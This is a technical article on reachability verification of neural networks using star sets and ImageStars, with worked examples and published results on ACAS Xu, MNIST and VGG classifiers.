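# Set-based reachability verification of convolutional networks, reinforcement learning policies and semantic segmentation networks

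## Reachable sets, star sets and what a proof says

Reachability verification is a method for proving properties of neural networks. A verifier takes a set of inputs, usually an infinite one, and computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the computed set contains none of the outputs the user has ruled out, the property holds for every input in the original set. Researchers developed the method on small feed-forward networks before extending it to image classifiers, controllers and networks that label images pixel by pixel, and most of the ideas already appear in the small networks.

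A feed-forward network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Each entry corresponds to one neuron. The nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as constants.

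### What testing leaves open

Each test covers one input, but a network with real-valued inputs can receive infinitely many. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) pointed out in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* that experiments cannot cover them all. A tester also cannot safely assume that the network behaves correctly between the inputs that passed, because a slight change to an input can make even a well-trained network respond in an unexpected and wrong way.

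*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how much random testing can miss. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the early prototype they studied, 45 small networks choose among five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Earlier work had estimated the collision risk from 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 random batches of that size. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and closed vertically, 150 million runs produced about seven near-collisions, an average of 0.07 per batch. Bak and Tran also searched with sets of states, working backwards from the collisions on a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. This search usually found a failure within a minute, and the failures recurred when they replayed them on the original networks.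 It found a failure with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while none of the random failures in these encounters involved a speed above 343 feet per second.

### The reachable set

The reachable set of a network f for an input set I is the set of all outputs f(x) with x in I. If U is the set of outputs that must never occur, the network is safe on I exactly when this reachable set and U have no point in common.

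A verifier computes the reachable set layer by layer, with the output set of one layer serving as the input set of the next. It must describe an infinite set with finitely many numbers, in a format that still works after both steps of a layer, the affine map (multiply by W, add b) and the ReLU. Xiang and colleagues used polyhedra, regions with flat faces that a computer can store as a list of linear inequalities. They proved that a ReLU layer turns a union of polyhedra into another union of polyhedra, so the same format can be used at every layer. They demonstrated the method on a network with random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. For inputs between −1 and 1, the reachable set consisted of 1,250 polyhedra and took about 20 minutes to compute on a personal computer, or 12 minutes with four cores in parallel.

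*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) scaled polyhedral analysis to the ACAS Xu networks. But applying an affine map to a polyhedron takes a lot of computation, as does repeatedly converting between its inequalities and its corners. Star sets avoid both problems. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues), presented at the 2019 Formal Methods symposium, brought them to neural networks. *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Differing Layers* (Masara, 2023) credits generalised star sets to Bak and Duggirala, who devised them in 2017 for large linear systems.

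### Star sets

A star set has a centre c, some generators v₁, …, vₘ, and a predicate, which is a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d. It stands for all the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

The centre and the generators are vectors in the same space as the set's points. The weights α are auxiliary numbers, and only the predicate limits them. For example, if c = (0, 0), v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), and each weight lies between −1 and 1, the star is the square with corners at (±1, ±1).

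Now send the square through an affine layer. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over sums, so

W(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + αₘ(Wvₘ).

The new centre is Wc + b and the new generators are Wvᵢ. The weights appear as before, so the constraints on them do not change. If W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b = (1, 0), the centre moves to (1, 0) and the generators become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The square becomes a diamond with corners at (3, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2), and the predicate is still "each weight between −1 and 1".

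Cutting a star leaves the other parts alone. Suppose only those points of the diamond matter whose first coordinate is at least zero. In terms of the weights, the condition is 1 + α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. That is one more linear constraint on α, so it joins the predicate, while the centre and the generators stay as they are. For a general half-space h·x ≤ g (everything on one side of a flat boundary), the new row is

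(h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·vₘ)αₘ ≤ g − h·c.

To find the range of one coordinate of a star, the verifier minimises and then maximises that coordinate over all weights that satisfy the predicate. Each of these is a linear program (LP), an optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. An LP solver can also check whether a star is empty, which is true exactly when no weights satisfy its predicate.

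Star sets have other names in the literature, including "constrained zonotope" and "AH-polytope", which Bak and Tran list. The definition allows c and vᵢ to be any kind of vector. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses this to describe a family of sets with one template, including the ImageStar, whose centre and generators are images.

### Two ways through a ReLU

The ReLU is the computationally demanding step. For each neuron, the verifier first finds the lower bound l and the upper bound u of the neuron's input over the current star. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and the verifier sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every generator. In both cases the result is a single star. The hard case is l < 0 < u, where the neuron is undecided because its input is positive at some points of the star and negative at others.

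Exact analysis splits the star at zero. In the diamond above, the first coordinate runs from −1 to 3, so its neuron is undecided. One half gets the constraint 1 + α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and passes through unchanged. The other gets 1 + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and its first coordinate is set to zero, leaving the centre (0, 0) and the generators (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second coordinate still takes both signs in each half, so the second neuron splits both halves and the layer outputs four stars.

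With N undecided neurons, the number of sets can reach 2ᴺ. In practice it stays far lower because many of the combinations are empty. The example of Xiang and colleagues has 49 hidden neurons, which allow for about 560 trillion polyhedra, but the computation produced only 1,250. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons. The growth can still exhaust memory or time. In the same star-set paper, they looked for the largest pixel disturbance under which a handwritten-digit classifier provably keeps its answer on one image of a 1. On a network with 140 neurons, the exact method reached 0.0058 (on their normalised pixel scale) and then ran out of memory. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it hit the one-hour limit.

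Over-approximate analysis never splits. It keeps a single star and lets that star grow somewhat too large. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, set the step out clearly. For an undecided neuron with input x, the verifier erases the old coordinate and puts a new weight y in its place, under three constraints:

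y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These three lines, plotted against x, enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph forms the two lower sides, so the triangle contains every correct pair (x, y), along with many incorrect ones. Each undecided neuron adds one weight and three constraints, so the description grows linearly with the number of these neurons instead of doubling with each one. Antal and colleagues say that no convex relaxation with linear constraints is tighter. This is true for a single neuron considered alone with given bounds, because the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between those bounds.

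### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is a roundabout way to compute the absolute value of x, so the true range of y is [0, 1].

The crudest method tracks an interval for each neuron. The input of each ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so each output lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Sums above 1 are impossible, because the inputs are x and −x and the two outputs can't both be positive at once. Interval arithmetic includes these sums because it doesn't track how the inputs are related.

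A star does keep this record, because both coordinates depend on the same weight. The input star has centre 0, generator 1 and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first layer turns it into the points (α, −α). The exact method splits at the first neuron:

- For α ≥ 0 the first coordinate stays α. The second is −α, which is never positive here, so it becomes 0 without a further split. The output is y = α, with α in [0, 1].
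- For α ≤ 0 the first coordinate becomes 0. The second is −α, which is never negative here, and stays. The output is y = −α, with α in [−1, 0].

That makes two stars, each with the range [0, 1]. Two undecided neurons could have produced four stars, but the first split also determined the sign of the second neuron's input.

In the triangle method, both neurons have bounds l = −1 and u = 1. Let p and q be the relaxed values of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The constraints are p ≥ 0, p ≥ x and p ≤ (x + 1)/2, and q ≥ 0, q ≥ −x and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two upper bounds cancels x and gives p + q ≤ 1. The range of p + q is again [0, 1], computed with one star and no split.

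The set behind that range is still too big. At x = 0 the constraints allow p = ½ and q = ½, which gives y = 1, but the network outputs 0 there. No choice of constraints can exclude the pair (x, y) = (0, 1) if the verifier uses a single convex set. The set must contain (−1, 1) and (1, 1), because the network produces both, so it must also contain their midpoint, (0, 1).

Whether the surplus matters depends on the property. Either star method can prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, but intervals cannot. The output also stays below 0.9 whenever x is between −0.1 and 0.1, but the big triangle star cannot prove this because it contains the point (0, 1). A second run on the smaller input set [−0.1, 0.1] can, because l = −0.1 and u = 0.1 there, and the same sum gives y ≤ 0.1. Many verifiers use the fact that shrinking the input set shrinks the triangles.

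### Proved, violated, unknown

A verification method is sound if it never reports an unsafe case as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. The exact star method is both. The triangle method is sound but not complete. It computes a larger set that contains the reachable set, so if the larger set avoids the forbidden region, the reachable set does too. But if the larger set overlaps the forbidden region, the overlap may consist entirely of points outside the reachable set.

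A run can therefore end with one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the computed set and the forbidden region do not overlap. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input that produces a forbidden output when run through the network. "Unknown" means that an over-approximation overlaps the forbidden region but nobody has found a counterexample. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University that responds to such an overlap by running simulations from the input set. It reports "unsafe" if one of them breaks the property and "unknown" otherwise.

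The exact method can find all the counterexamples rather than just one, because its splits and cuts only add constraints on the original weights α. If an output star meets the forbidden region, the verifier adds that region's constraints to the star's predicate, then combines this predicate with the original centre and generators. This gives all the inputs that reach the forbidden region through that star. In the worked example, the claim "y never exceeds 0.8" fails, and the two stars give exactly the inputs above 0.8 and below −0.8. Tran and colleagues tested a property that fails on the ACAS Xu network with 421 stars. Sixty of the stars met the forbidden region, and assembling the full set of bad inputs from them took about a second.

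In the annual competition for these tools, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correctly reported violation, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide an input, and the organisers run the network on it.

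A proof applies only to the weights, input set and forbidden region it was computed for. For example, property φ₃ of the ACAS Xu benchmark requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Of the 45 networks, 42 provably satisfy it. Bak and Tran still found collisions with the same family of networks running in a feedback loop, because one correct advisory does not guarantee safety after the aircraft turns and the networks run again a second later.

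### Stars and other kinds of set

Intervals take the least computation of any set description, but they don't record relations between neurons. A zonotope has a centre and generators like a star, but the only constraint on its weights is that each lies between −1 and 1. It passes through affine layers as easily as a star, and its bounds need only addition, whereas a star may need an LP for each. It is less precise at the ReLU because it cannot store the triangle's inequalities. Instead, it encloses the bent line in a parallelogram, which for x in [−1, 1] admits "outputs" of ReLU(x) as low as −0.5. Polytopes (bounded polyhedra) can describe exactly the same sets as stars with linear predicates, but an affine map is hard to compute on a list of inequalities and takes only one matrix multiplication on a star.

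The 2020 tool paper applied three of these methods to φ₃ and a related property, φ₄, on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The times are totals across the networks.

| Method | φ₃ proved | φ₃ violated | φ₃ unknown | φ₃ time | φ₄ proved | φ₄ violated | φ₄ unknown | φ₄ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 s | 42 | 3 | 0 | 470 s |
| Triangle star | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 s | 32 | 0 | 13 | 19 s |
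| Zonotope | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 s | 1 | 0 | 44 | 5 s |

Of the triangle star's 16 unknowns on φ₃, 13 were safe networks that it failed to prove safe and 3 were real violations. It also missed some safe cases in the star-set paper of 2019, where it proved 14 of 17. Zonotopes proved 5 of the same cases, and an "abstract domain" method, which keeps only one of the triangle's two lower bounds, proved 6. The paper used its own re-implementations of both rival methods, so these figures compare the kinds of set more than the original programs. On digit classifiers with a single hidden layer, all three methods certified the same disturbance. The tighter triangle helped only in deeper networks, where errors accumulate from layer to layer.

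The 2019 paper reports that exact stars are on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, but the stars ran on 90 processor cores and Reluplex did not use parallel computing. On the one network for which the paper also gives a single-core time, stars took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. The gain over polyhedra is much clearer, since the polyhedron method exceeded its one-hour limit on 7 of the 17 cases and exact stars finished all of them. In the 2020 comparison, ReluVal, a verifier that works with intervals and splits the input set into ever smaller pieces, settled all 45 networks on φ₃ in 416 seconds and on φ₄ in 27, much faster than exact stars. Splitting takes little computation with the five inputs of these networks, but much more with the thousands of inputs in an image.

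Star-based verifiers do not lead the field today. In the 2026 competition, NNV came fifth of thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first. It pushes linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. But a star-based verifier gives the user the reachable set itself. The user can then check a second property on the same inputs with only another intersection, or use the set as the starting point for a further computation.

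## Carrying a set of images through a convolutional network

The networks in the previous section take a plain list of numbers. A convolutional network, the usual design for image classification, takes a grid of pixels with a height, a width and one or more channels (one for a grey image, three for a colour image). Most of its layers work on small neighbourhoods of the grid. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapted star sets to these networks. An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and generators are images. For images of height h and width w with n channels, the verifier stores the centre and the m generators together as one array of h × w × n × (m + 1) numbers, and stores the constraints separately.

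The running example in their paper is a 4 × 4 grey image in which one pixel can shift by up to 2 in either direction. That pixel lies in the top-left quarter of the image, a 2 × 2 patch with the rows

(0, 4 + α)
(2, 3)

where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The centre of this patch has the rows (0, 4) and (2, 3). Its single generator has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), because only one pixel depends on α. The patch is large enough to show what every kind of layer does to the set.

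### Writing an attack as an ImageStar

A classifier is robust on a set of images if it labels every image in the set correctly. To prove this, the user must first specify all the images that an attacker or ordinary noise could produce. The patch above represents this set for one disturbed pixel.

If every pixel can change independently, the ImageStar needs one generator per pixel, with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere. In VeriVITAL's *Image Classification*, a tutorial for the NNV toolbox, the user supplies one image with the lowest permitted value of each pixel and another with the highest, and NNV builds the set between them. The example lets each pixel of a 28 × 28 handwritten digit change by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The user clips both images to that scale, so a black pixel can become lighter but its value can't fall below 0.

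This kind of set grows quickly with image size. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so the set needs 784 generators of 784 numbers each, about 5 MB in double precision. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its generators would take up 181 GB before the first layer is applied.

Tran and colleagues used smaller attacks on digit classifiers, darkening only the brightest pixels. Each pixel with a value xᵢ at or above a threshold d could take any value between 0 and δxᵢ. The attack affects 15 pixels per image on average with d = 250 and 25 with d = 240, and the ImageStar needs only one generator per attacked pixel. Its centre is the image with the attacked pixels set to zero, and each weight runs from 0 to δxᵢ. With δ = 0.01, a pixel that was 255 ends up between 0 and 2.55, so the attacked pixels are almost black in every image in the set. The set doesn't contain the original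 image or any half-darkened version of it, which would require a δ close to 1.

For VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each, they used a single generator. They took a photograph of a bell pepper and ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Subtracting the original image from the adversarial one gives a difference image, and the set is

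original + (l + δ) × difference, where 0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ.

The set begins at a fraction l of the way from the original image to the adversarial one, so l = 0 is the original and l = 0.5 is halfway. The width δₘₐₓ is the fraction of this line that the set covers. Tran and colleagues chose widths of 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one and two ten-millionths of the distance between the two images. All the pixels move together along the line, so one generator is enough even for a large colour image.

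Other linear disturbances fit the same format. A generator with a 1 at every pixel brightens the whole image evenly, and a constraint such as α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 caps the combined change of two pixels. But the user must specify in advance which pixels can change. Covering attacks on any one pixel of a 28 × 28 image requires 784 separate ImageStars, one per pixel, and covering attacks on any two requires 306,936, one per pair.

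### Layers that cause no loss of precision

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath, sums the products and adds a bias. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions.

Take a filter with the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), a bias of −1 and a stride of 2, so that it covers each quarter of the 4 × 4 image once. On the patch it gives

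1 × 0 + 1 × (4 + α) − 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 − 1 = 1 + α.

The verifier reaches this result without handling α. It applies the full convolution to the centre, which gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. It applies the convolution without the bias to the generator, which also gives 1. The new ImageStar is 1 + α × 1, and the constraint on α is unchanged. Convolution without the bias is linear, so this works for the same reason as the affine map of a star set.

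The verifier must add the bias only once. If it also added the bias to the generator, the generator's entry would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the new set would contain only the value 1. The true output ranges from −1 to 3, so the verifier could report an unsafe network as safe.

Two other settings of a convolutional layer, padding and dilation, don't change the rule. Padding surrounds the image with extra pixels, usually zeros, and the verifier adds the same zeros around the centre and around each generator. Dilation leaves gaps between the pixels that the filter covers.

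Average pooling replaces each small region of the image with its mean. It has no bias, so the verifier applies the same operation to the centre and the generators. For the patch, the centre averages to 2.25 and the generator to 0.25, so the output is 2.25 + 0.25α.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel by the formula

y = s(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + t.

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over the training data, s and t are numbers the network learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All five are fixed after training, so the formula is a multiplication followed by a shift. The verifier applies both steps to the centre, but it only applies the multiplication, by s/√(σ² + ε), to the generators. For example, with μ = 1, σ² + ε = 4, s = 3 and t = 0.5, the value 1 + α becomes 0.5 + 1.5α.

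Fully connected layers usually come near the end of the network. To handle them, the verifier flattens the centre and each generator into vectors. The ImageStar is then an ordinary star set, and the verifier applies the layer's affine map as in the previous section.

Each of the four layers turns one ImageStar into a single new ImageStar containing exactly the outputs the layer can produce from the input set. The predicate doesn't change, and the verifier solves no LPs for these layers.

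Keeping the images as images also saves a great deal of work. A convolution is an affine map, so the verifier could flatten everything at the start and use ordinary star sets throughout, but each convolution would then become a dense matrix multiplication, as VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, a page of the NNV documentation, points out. The first layer of VGG19 takes 150,528 numbers and outputs 224 × 224 × 64, or about 3.2 million. The full matrix would have about 480 billion entries, whereas the layer's filters have only 1,728 weights. Almost all the matrix entries are zero, since each output value depends on only 27 input values. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) does convert each convolution into a matrix, because its method first shrinks the network and needs every layer in fully connected form, but it stores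 the matrix in a sparse format that leaves out the zeros.

The rule for linear layers doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either. For video, Tumlin and colleagues add a dimension for the frames and call the result a VolumeStar. The verifier applies the network's three-dimensional convolutions to the centre video and to each generator video.

### ReLU, pixel by pixel

A ReLU layer treats every pixel as a separate neuron, so the exact split and the triangle from the previous section apply here too. The filter's output 1 + α lies between −1 and 3, so its sign is undecided. The exact method splits the set at α = −1. One ImageStar has α between −1 and 2 and keeps the value 1 + α. The other has α between −2 and −1, and the verifier sets the pixel to zero in that ImageStar's centre and generator. The verifier keeps the variable α because other pixels may depend on it.

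The over-approximate method introduces a new weight β for the pixel's output. With the bounds −1 and 3, the triangle is

β ≥ 0, β ≥ 1 + α, β ≤ 1.5 + 0.75α.

The verifier sets all the pixel's old entries in the array to zero and adds a new generator image with a 1 at this pixel and zeros everywhere else. The set is now slightly too large. At α = −1 the network outputs 0, but the constraints allow any β up to 0.75.

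### Max pooling

Max pooling replaces each region with its largest pixel value. It is not linear, because which pixel is largest can depend on the weights. On the patch, it takes the maximum of 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0. The values 2 and 0 are never the maximum, because 3 is always larger. The maximum is the disturbed pixel's value, 4 + α, when α ≥ −1, and 3 when α ≤ −1.

The exact method again splits the set at α = −1. In the first ImageStar the pooled value is 4 + α, and in the second it is 3. The algorithm first lists the pixels that could be the maximum in each region. If a region has only one candidate, the algorithm copies that pixel's entries from the centre and the generators into the output. If a region has several, it makes one ImageStar per candidate and adds to each the constraints under which that candidate is the largest.

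To avoid splitting, the over-approximate method uses a new weight β for the maximum, under the constraints

β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, β ≤ 6.

The upper bound of 6 is the highest value any pixel in the region can reach. It applies for every α, even though the maximum is near 6 only when α is close to 2. At α = −2, the true maximum is 3, but the constraints still allow 6.

On this patch, the maximum equals 3 + ReLU(1 + α), so adding 3 to the upper side of the ReLU's triangle gives a tighter ceiling, β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α. This ceiling is exact at both ends, where it equals 3 at α = −2 and 6 at α = 2. Over this range of α, the area between the flat ceiling and the true maximum is 7.5, compared with 1.5 for the sloping ceiling.

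Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a general formula for a sloping ceiling. Let xᵢ be the pixel with the highest upper bound uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower bound, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper bound in the region. Unless xᵢ is always the largest pixel, the ceiling is

β ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

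The formula gives a valid upper bound in both cases. If some other pixel is the largest, the maximum is at most uⱼ, and the right-hand side is at least uⱼ. If xᵢ is the largest, the right-hand side is at least xᵢ, because it rises in a straight line from uⱼ to uᵢ. On the patch, uᵢ = 6, lᵢ = 2 and uⱼ = 3, so the bound is again 4.5 + 0.75α.

The verifier MaxLin keeps only one lower bound for the maximum, the value of the pixel whose range has the highest midpoint. In this example, that bound is 4 + α, which allows a value of 2 at α = −2, although the maximum never falls below 3. The ImageStar method avoids this error by keeping all the lower bounds. The sloping upper bound is a linear inequality, so a verifier could add it to an ImageStar's predicate and have the better bound both above and below the maximum.

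### Checking the label

The last fully connected layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Tran and colleagues leave softmax out of the analysis because it never changes which class has the highest score.

To prove that the network always picks class t, the verifier must show that t's score exceeds every other score throughout the final star. The simplest check is whether the lowest possible score of t is above the highest possible score of every other class. If it is, the network is robust on the set. But the ranges can overlap even when t always scores highest. Suppose two scores are 5 + 2α and 4 + 2α, with α between −1 and 1. Their ranges are [3, 7] and [2, 6], yet the first score is always exactly 1 higher. An LP can prove that the first is always higher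 by minimising the difference between the two scores, because it uses the same α in both.

The VeriVITAL tutorial recommends first running the original image and the two boundary images through the network in the ordinary way. A wrong label on any of them shows within milliseconds that the network is not robust over the set, which makes the reachability analysis unnecessary.

### How quickly the sets multiply

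The exact method's limit of 2ᴺ sets also applies to a ReLU layer with N undecided pixels. The first ReLU layer of VGG19 has 3.2 million pixels, so this limit can have more than 960,000 digits. If a max pooling layer has regions of p₁ × p₂ pixels and an output of height h, width w and n channels, each output pixel has up to p₁p₂ candidates for the maximum, and the number of ImageStars can reach (p₁p₂)ʰʷⁿ. For 2 × 2 pooling on a 4 × 4 grey image, that is 4⁴ = 256.

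Real runs stay far below these figures, and how far depends largely on the number of weights in the input set. With a single weight, as on the line between the bell pepper and its adversarial version, each undecided pixel changes sign at one value of α. N undecided pixels therefore cut the range of α into at most N + 1 pieces, and the layer outputs at most N + 1 ImageStars. In a darkening attack with 15 weights, each undecided pixel instead cuts a 15-dimensional region with a flat boundary, and a hundred such cuts can produce more than 10¹⁷ pieces. This is why exact analysis of a network as large as VGG19 is possible on a short line segment but would be infeasible on a box around the whole image. Tran and colleagues concluded that the size of the input set affects performance more than anything else, and criticised earlier work for concentrating on the size of the network.

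The over-approximate method always keeps one ImageStar. A ReLU layer adds one weight and three constraints per undecided pixel. Max pooling adds at most one weight per output pixel. The published algorithm gives each of these weights p₁p₂ + 1 constraints: a lower bound for each pixel in the pooling region and one upper bound.

A practical advantage of exact analysis is that a computer can process the separate ImageStars in parallel. According to Ladner and colleagues, the choice between the two methods in the team's entry for the 2026 verification competition depended on the size of the network and of the input set.

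### The cost of finding bounds

Before either method can process a ReLU or max pooling layer, the verifier must determine which pixels are undecided and which could be the maximum. This step takes most of the running time. Tran and colleagues measured the total time for each type of layer in VGG19, using a segment of width 10⁻⁷ that starts halfway to the adversarial image.

| Type of layer | Number of layers | Total time |
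|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 16 | 3.5 s |
| Fully connected | 3 | 2.7 s |
| Max pooling | 5 | 113.9 s |
| ReLU | 18 | 75.6 s |

Max pooling and ReLU layers together account for 97% of the total time. The verifier spends this time solving linear programs, which it never needs for the other two types of layer.

Solving an LP for every bound would take far longer still. An ImageStar of size 224 × 224 × 32 has 1.6 million pixels, and each one needs two LPs. At 0.01 seconds per LP, solving all 3.2 million would take almost nine hours for a single layer. Tran and colleagues estimate about 10 hours.

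The verifier avoids most of this work by searching in two stages. It first estimates each pixel's range from the separate ranges of the weights, ignoring any constraint that links the weights. The upper estimate is the pixel's value in the centre plus the largest contribution that each generator could make on its own, and the lower estimate uses the smallest contributions instead. This takes only multiplication and addition. On the patch, it gives the disturbed pixel the range [2, 6], which already rules out the pixels with values 2 and 0 as candidates for the maximum.

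The estimated range always contains the true one, so if a pixel's estimated range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU doesn't need to split the set. But a split may be unnecessary even when the estimated range does cross zero. Suppose a pixel has the value α₁ − α₂, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and an earlier split has added the constraint α₁ ≤ α₂. From the bounds alone, the estimated range is [−2, 2]. With the constraint, the true range is [−2, 0], so the ReLU's output is always zero and no split is needed.

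In the second stage, the verifier solves LPs only for the pixels that the estimate left open, to determine which of them are really undecided. When the input set is tiny, most pixels stay far from zero and the estimate is enough to decide nearly all of them, but as the set grows, more pixels need the second stage and the saving shrinks.

### Why one set can take more memory than many

Over-approximation usually saves time because the verifier follows one set through the network instead of many. On VGG19, with the segment starting halfway to the adversarial image and a width of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the over-approximate method took 197. But with the segment starting 80% of the way along, the exact method took 175 seconds and the over-approximate method took 201. When there are few splits to avoid, the extra weights and constraints can make the later LPs larger without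 saving much time elsewhere.

Undecided pixels also take up memory, because each one adds a generator the size of a full image. Tran and colleagues give the example of 100 undecided pixels in the first ReLU layer of VGG19. The next convolutional layer then receives a 224 × 224 × 64 ImageStar with 100 generators. Each generator has 3.2 million numbers, so together they need about 2.4 GB in double precision. Undecided pixels use the most memory in the first few layers of an image classifier, where the images are usually largest. Pooling makes the images smaller later on, but the verifier has to keep every generator to the end of the network.

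When the exact method splits a set, it adds constraints but no generators. If the input is a line segment with one generator, each ImageStar after the split still consists of two images, its centre and its generator, and takes about 51 MB. A hundred undecided pixels produce at most 101 of these ImageStars. Together they would take about 5 GB, which is more than the single over-approximate set, but the verifier can carry one ImageStar through the rest of the network before starting on the next. It cannot divide the over-approximate set this way, because every image in that set depends on all the generators. The exact method becomes impractical when splitting produces too many ImageStars to store or process.

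Most of the 2.4 GB is zeros. When the verifier adds a generator for an undecided pixel, only one of the generator's 3.2 million entries is non-zero. After the next convolution, which has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, at most 576 entries are non-zero. *StarV*, a later tool by Tran, Choi and colleagues, uses a sparse version of the ImageStar that stores only the non-zero entries.

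## How much has been proved about image classifiers

Tran and colleagues published the first ImageStar experiments in 2020. They tested three small networks that read handwritten digits and two large ones, VGG16 and VGG19, that classify photographs. Some of their proof rates reach 100%, but each rate applies to only one kind of input set, and most of these sets are very narrow. Readers therefore need the width of the set as well as the percentage to judge a result.

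### Handwritten digits

The digit networks classify 28 × 28 images from MNIST with accuracies of 98% (small), 99.7% (medium) and 99.9% (large). For each network, Tran and colleagues took 100 images that it classified correctly and applied the darkening attack from the previous section. In this attack, d is the brightness threshold for attacked pixels and δ sets their permitted range.

They compared the over-approximate ImageStar method with zonotopes and with the polytope method of a tool called DeepPoly, which keeps only one of the triangle's two lower bounds. Zonotopes proved nothing on any of the three networks. The other two methods gave these results at d = 240:

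| Network | δ | Polytope: images proved | ImageStar: images proved | Polytope time | ImageStar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 72 | 73 | 18 s | 26 s |
| Small | 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 0.005 | 69 | 90 | 302 s | 103 s |
| Medium | 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 0.005 | 81 | 99 | 1,872 s | 123 s |
| Large | 0.015 | out of memory | 99 | – | 1,523 s |

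On the medium network with δ = 0.015, ImageStar proved 88% of the images robust and the polytope method proved 38%. The network is therefore robust on at least 50 of the images where the polytope method failed. As with the digit classifiers in the first section, the polytope method's looser bounds prevent few proofs in the small network but many in the deeper ones.

ImageStar could not prove 12 of the images robust. With δ = 0.005, the permitted range is only a third as wide, but ImageStar still fails on 10, so the approximation is probably not the main cause of most of these failures. The attack blacks out some of a digit's brightest pixels, which may actually change the label for a few digits.

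Tran and colleagues re-implemented both rival methods in their own toolbox, NNV, so the running times in their comparison are weak evidence of the original programs' speed. Their zonotope code took 93 seconds on one digit, while ImageStar took 0.74 seconds. DeepZ, the original zonotope tool, did much better when they ran it in an appendix, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The network classified only 48 of the 100 chosen images correctly, and the attack brightened pixels that were already almost white. For the widest set, ImageStar proved 46 of the 48 images in 468 seconds and DeepZ proved 44 in 129 seconds. DeepZ solves no linear programs, so its time hardly changed as the sets grew, while ImageStar's rose sixfold. On this evidence, ImageStar is slightly more precise than the original zonotope tool but much slower on wide sets.

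### A very short line through a photograph of a pepper

For VGG16 and VGG19, Tran and colleagues used the line segments described in the previous section, with 20 photographs of bell peppers. The segments began 96%, 97% or 98% of the way to the adversarial image and were 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide. The over-approximate method proved that VGG16 recognises the pepper throughout the segment for 17 of the 20 photographs at every setting. For VGG19, it proved this for all 20 at 96% and 97%, and for 19 at 98%. The polytope method gave the same counts at every setting.

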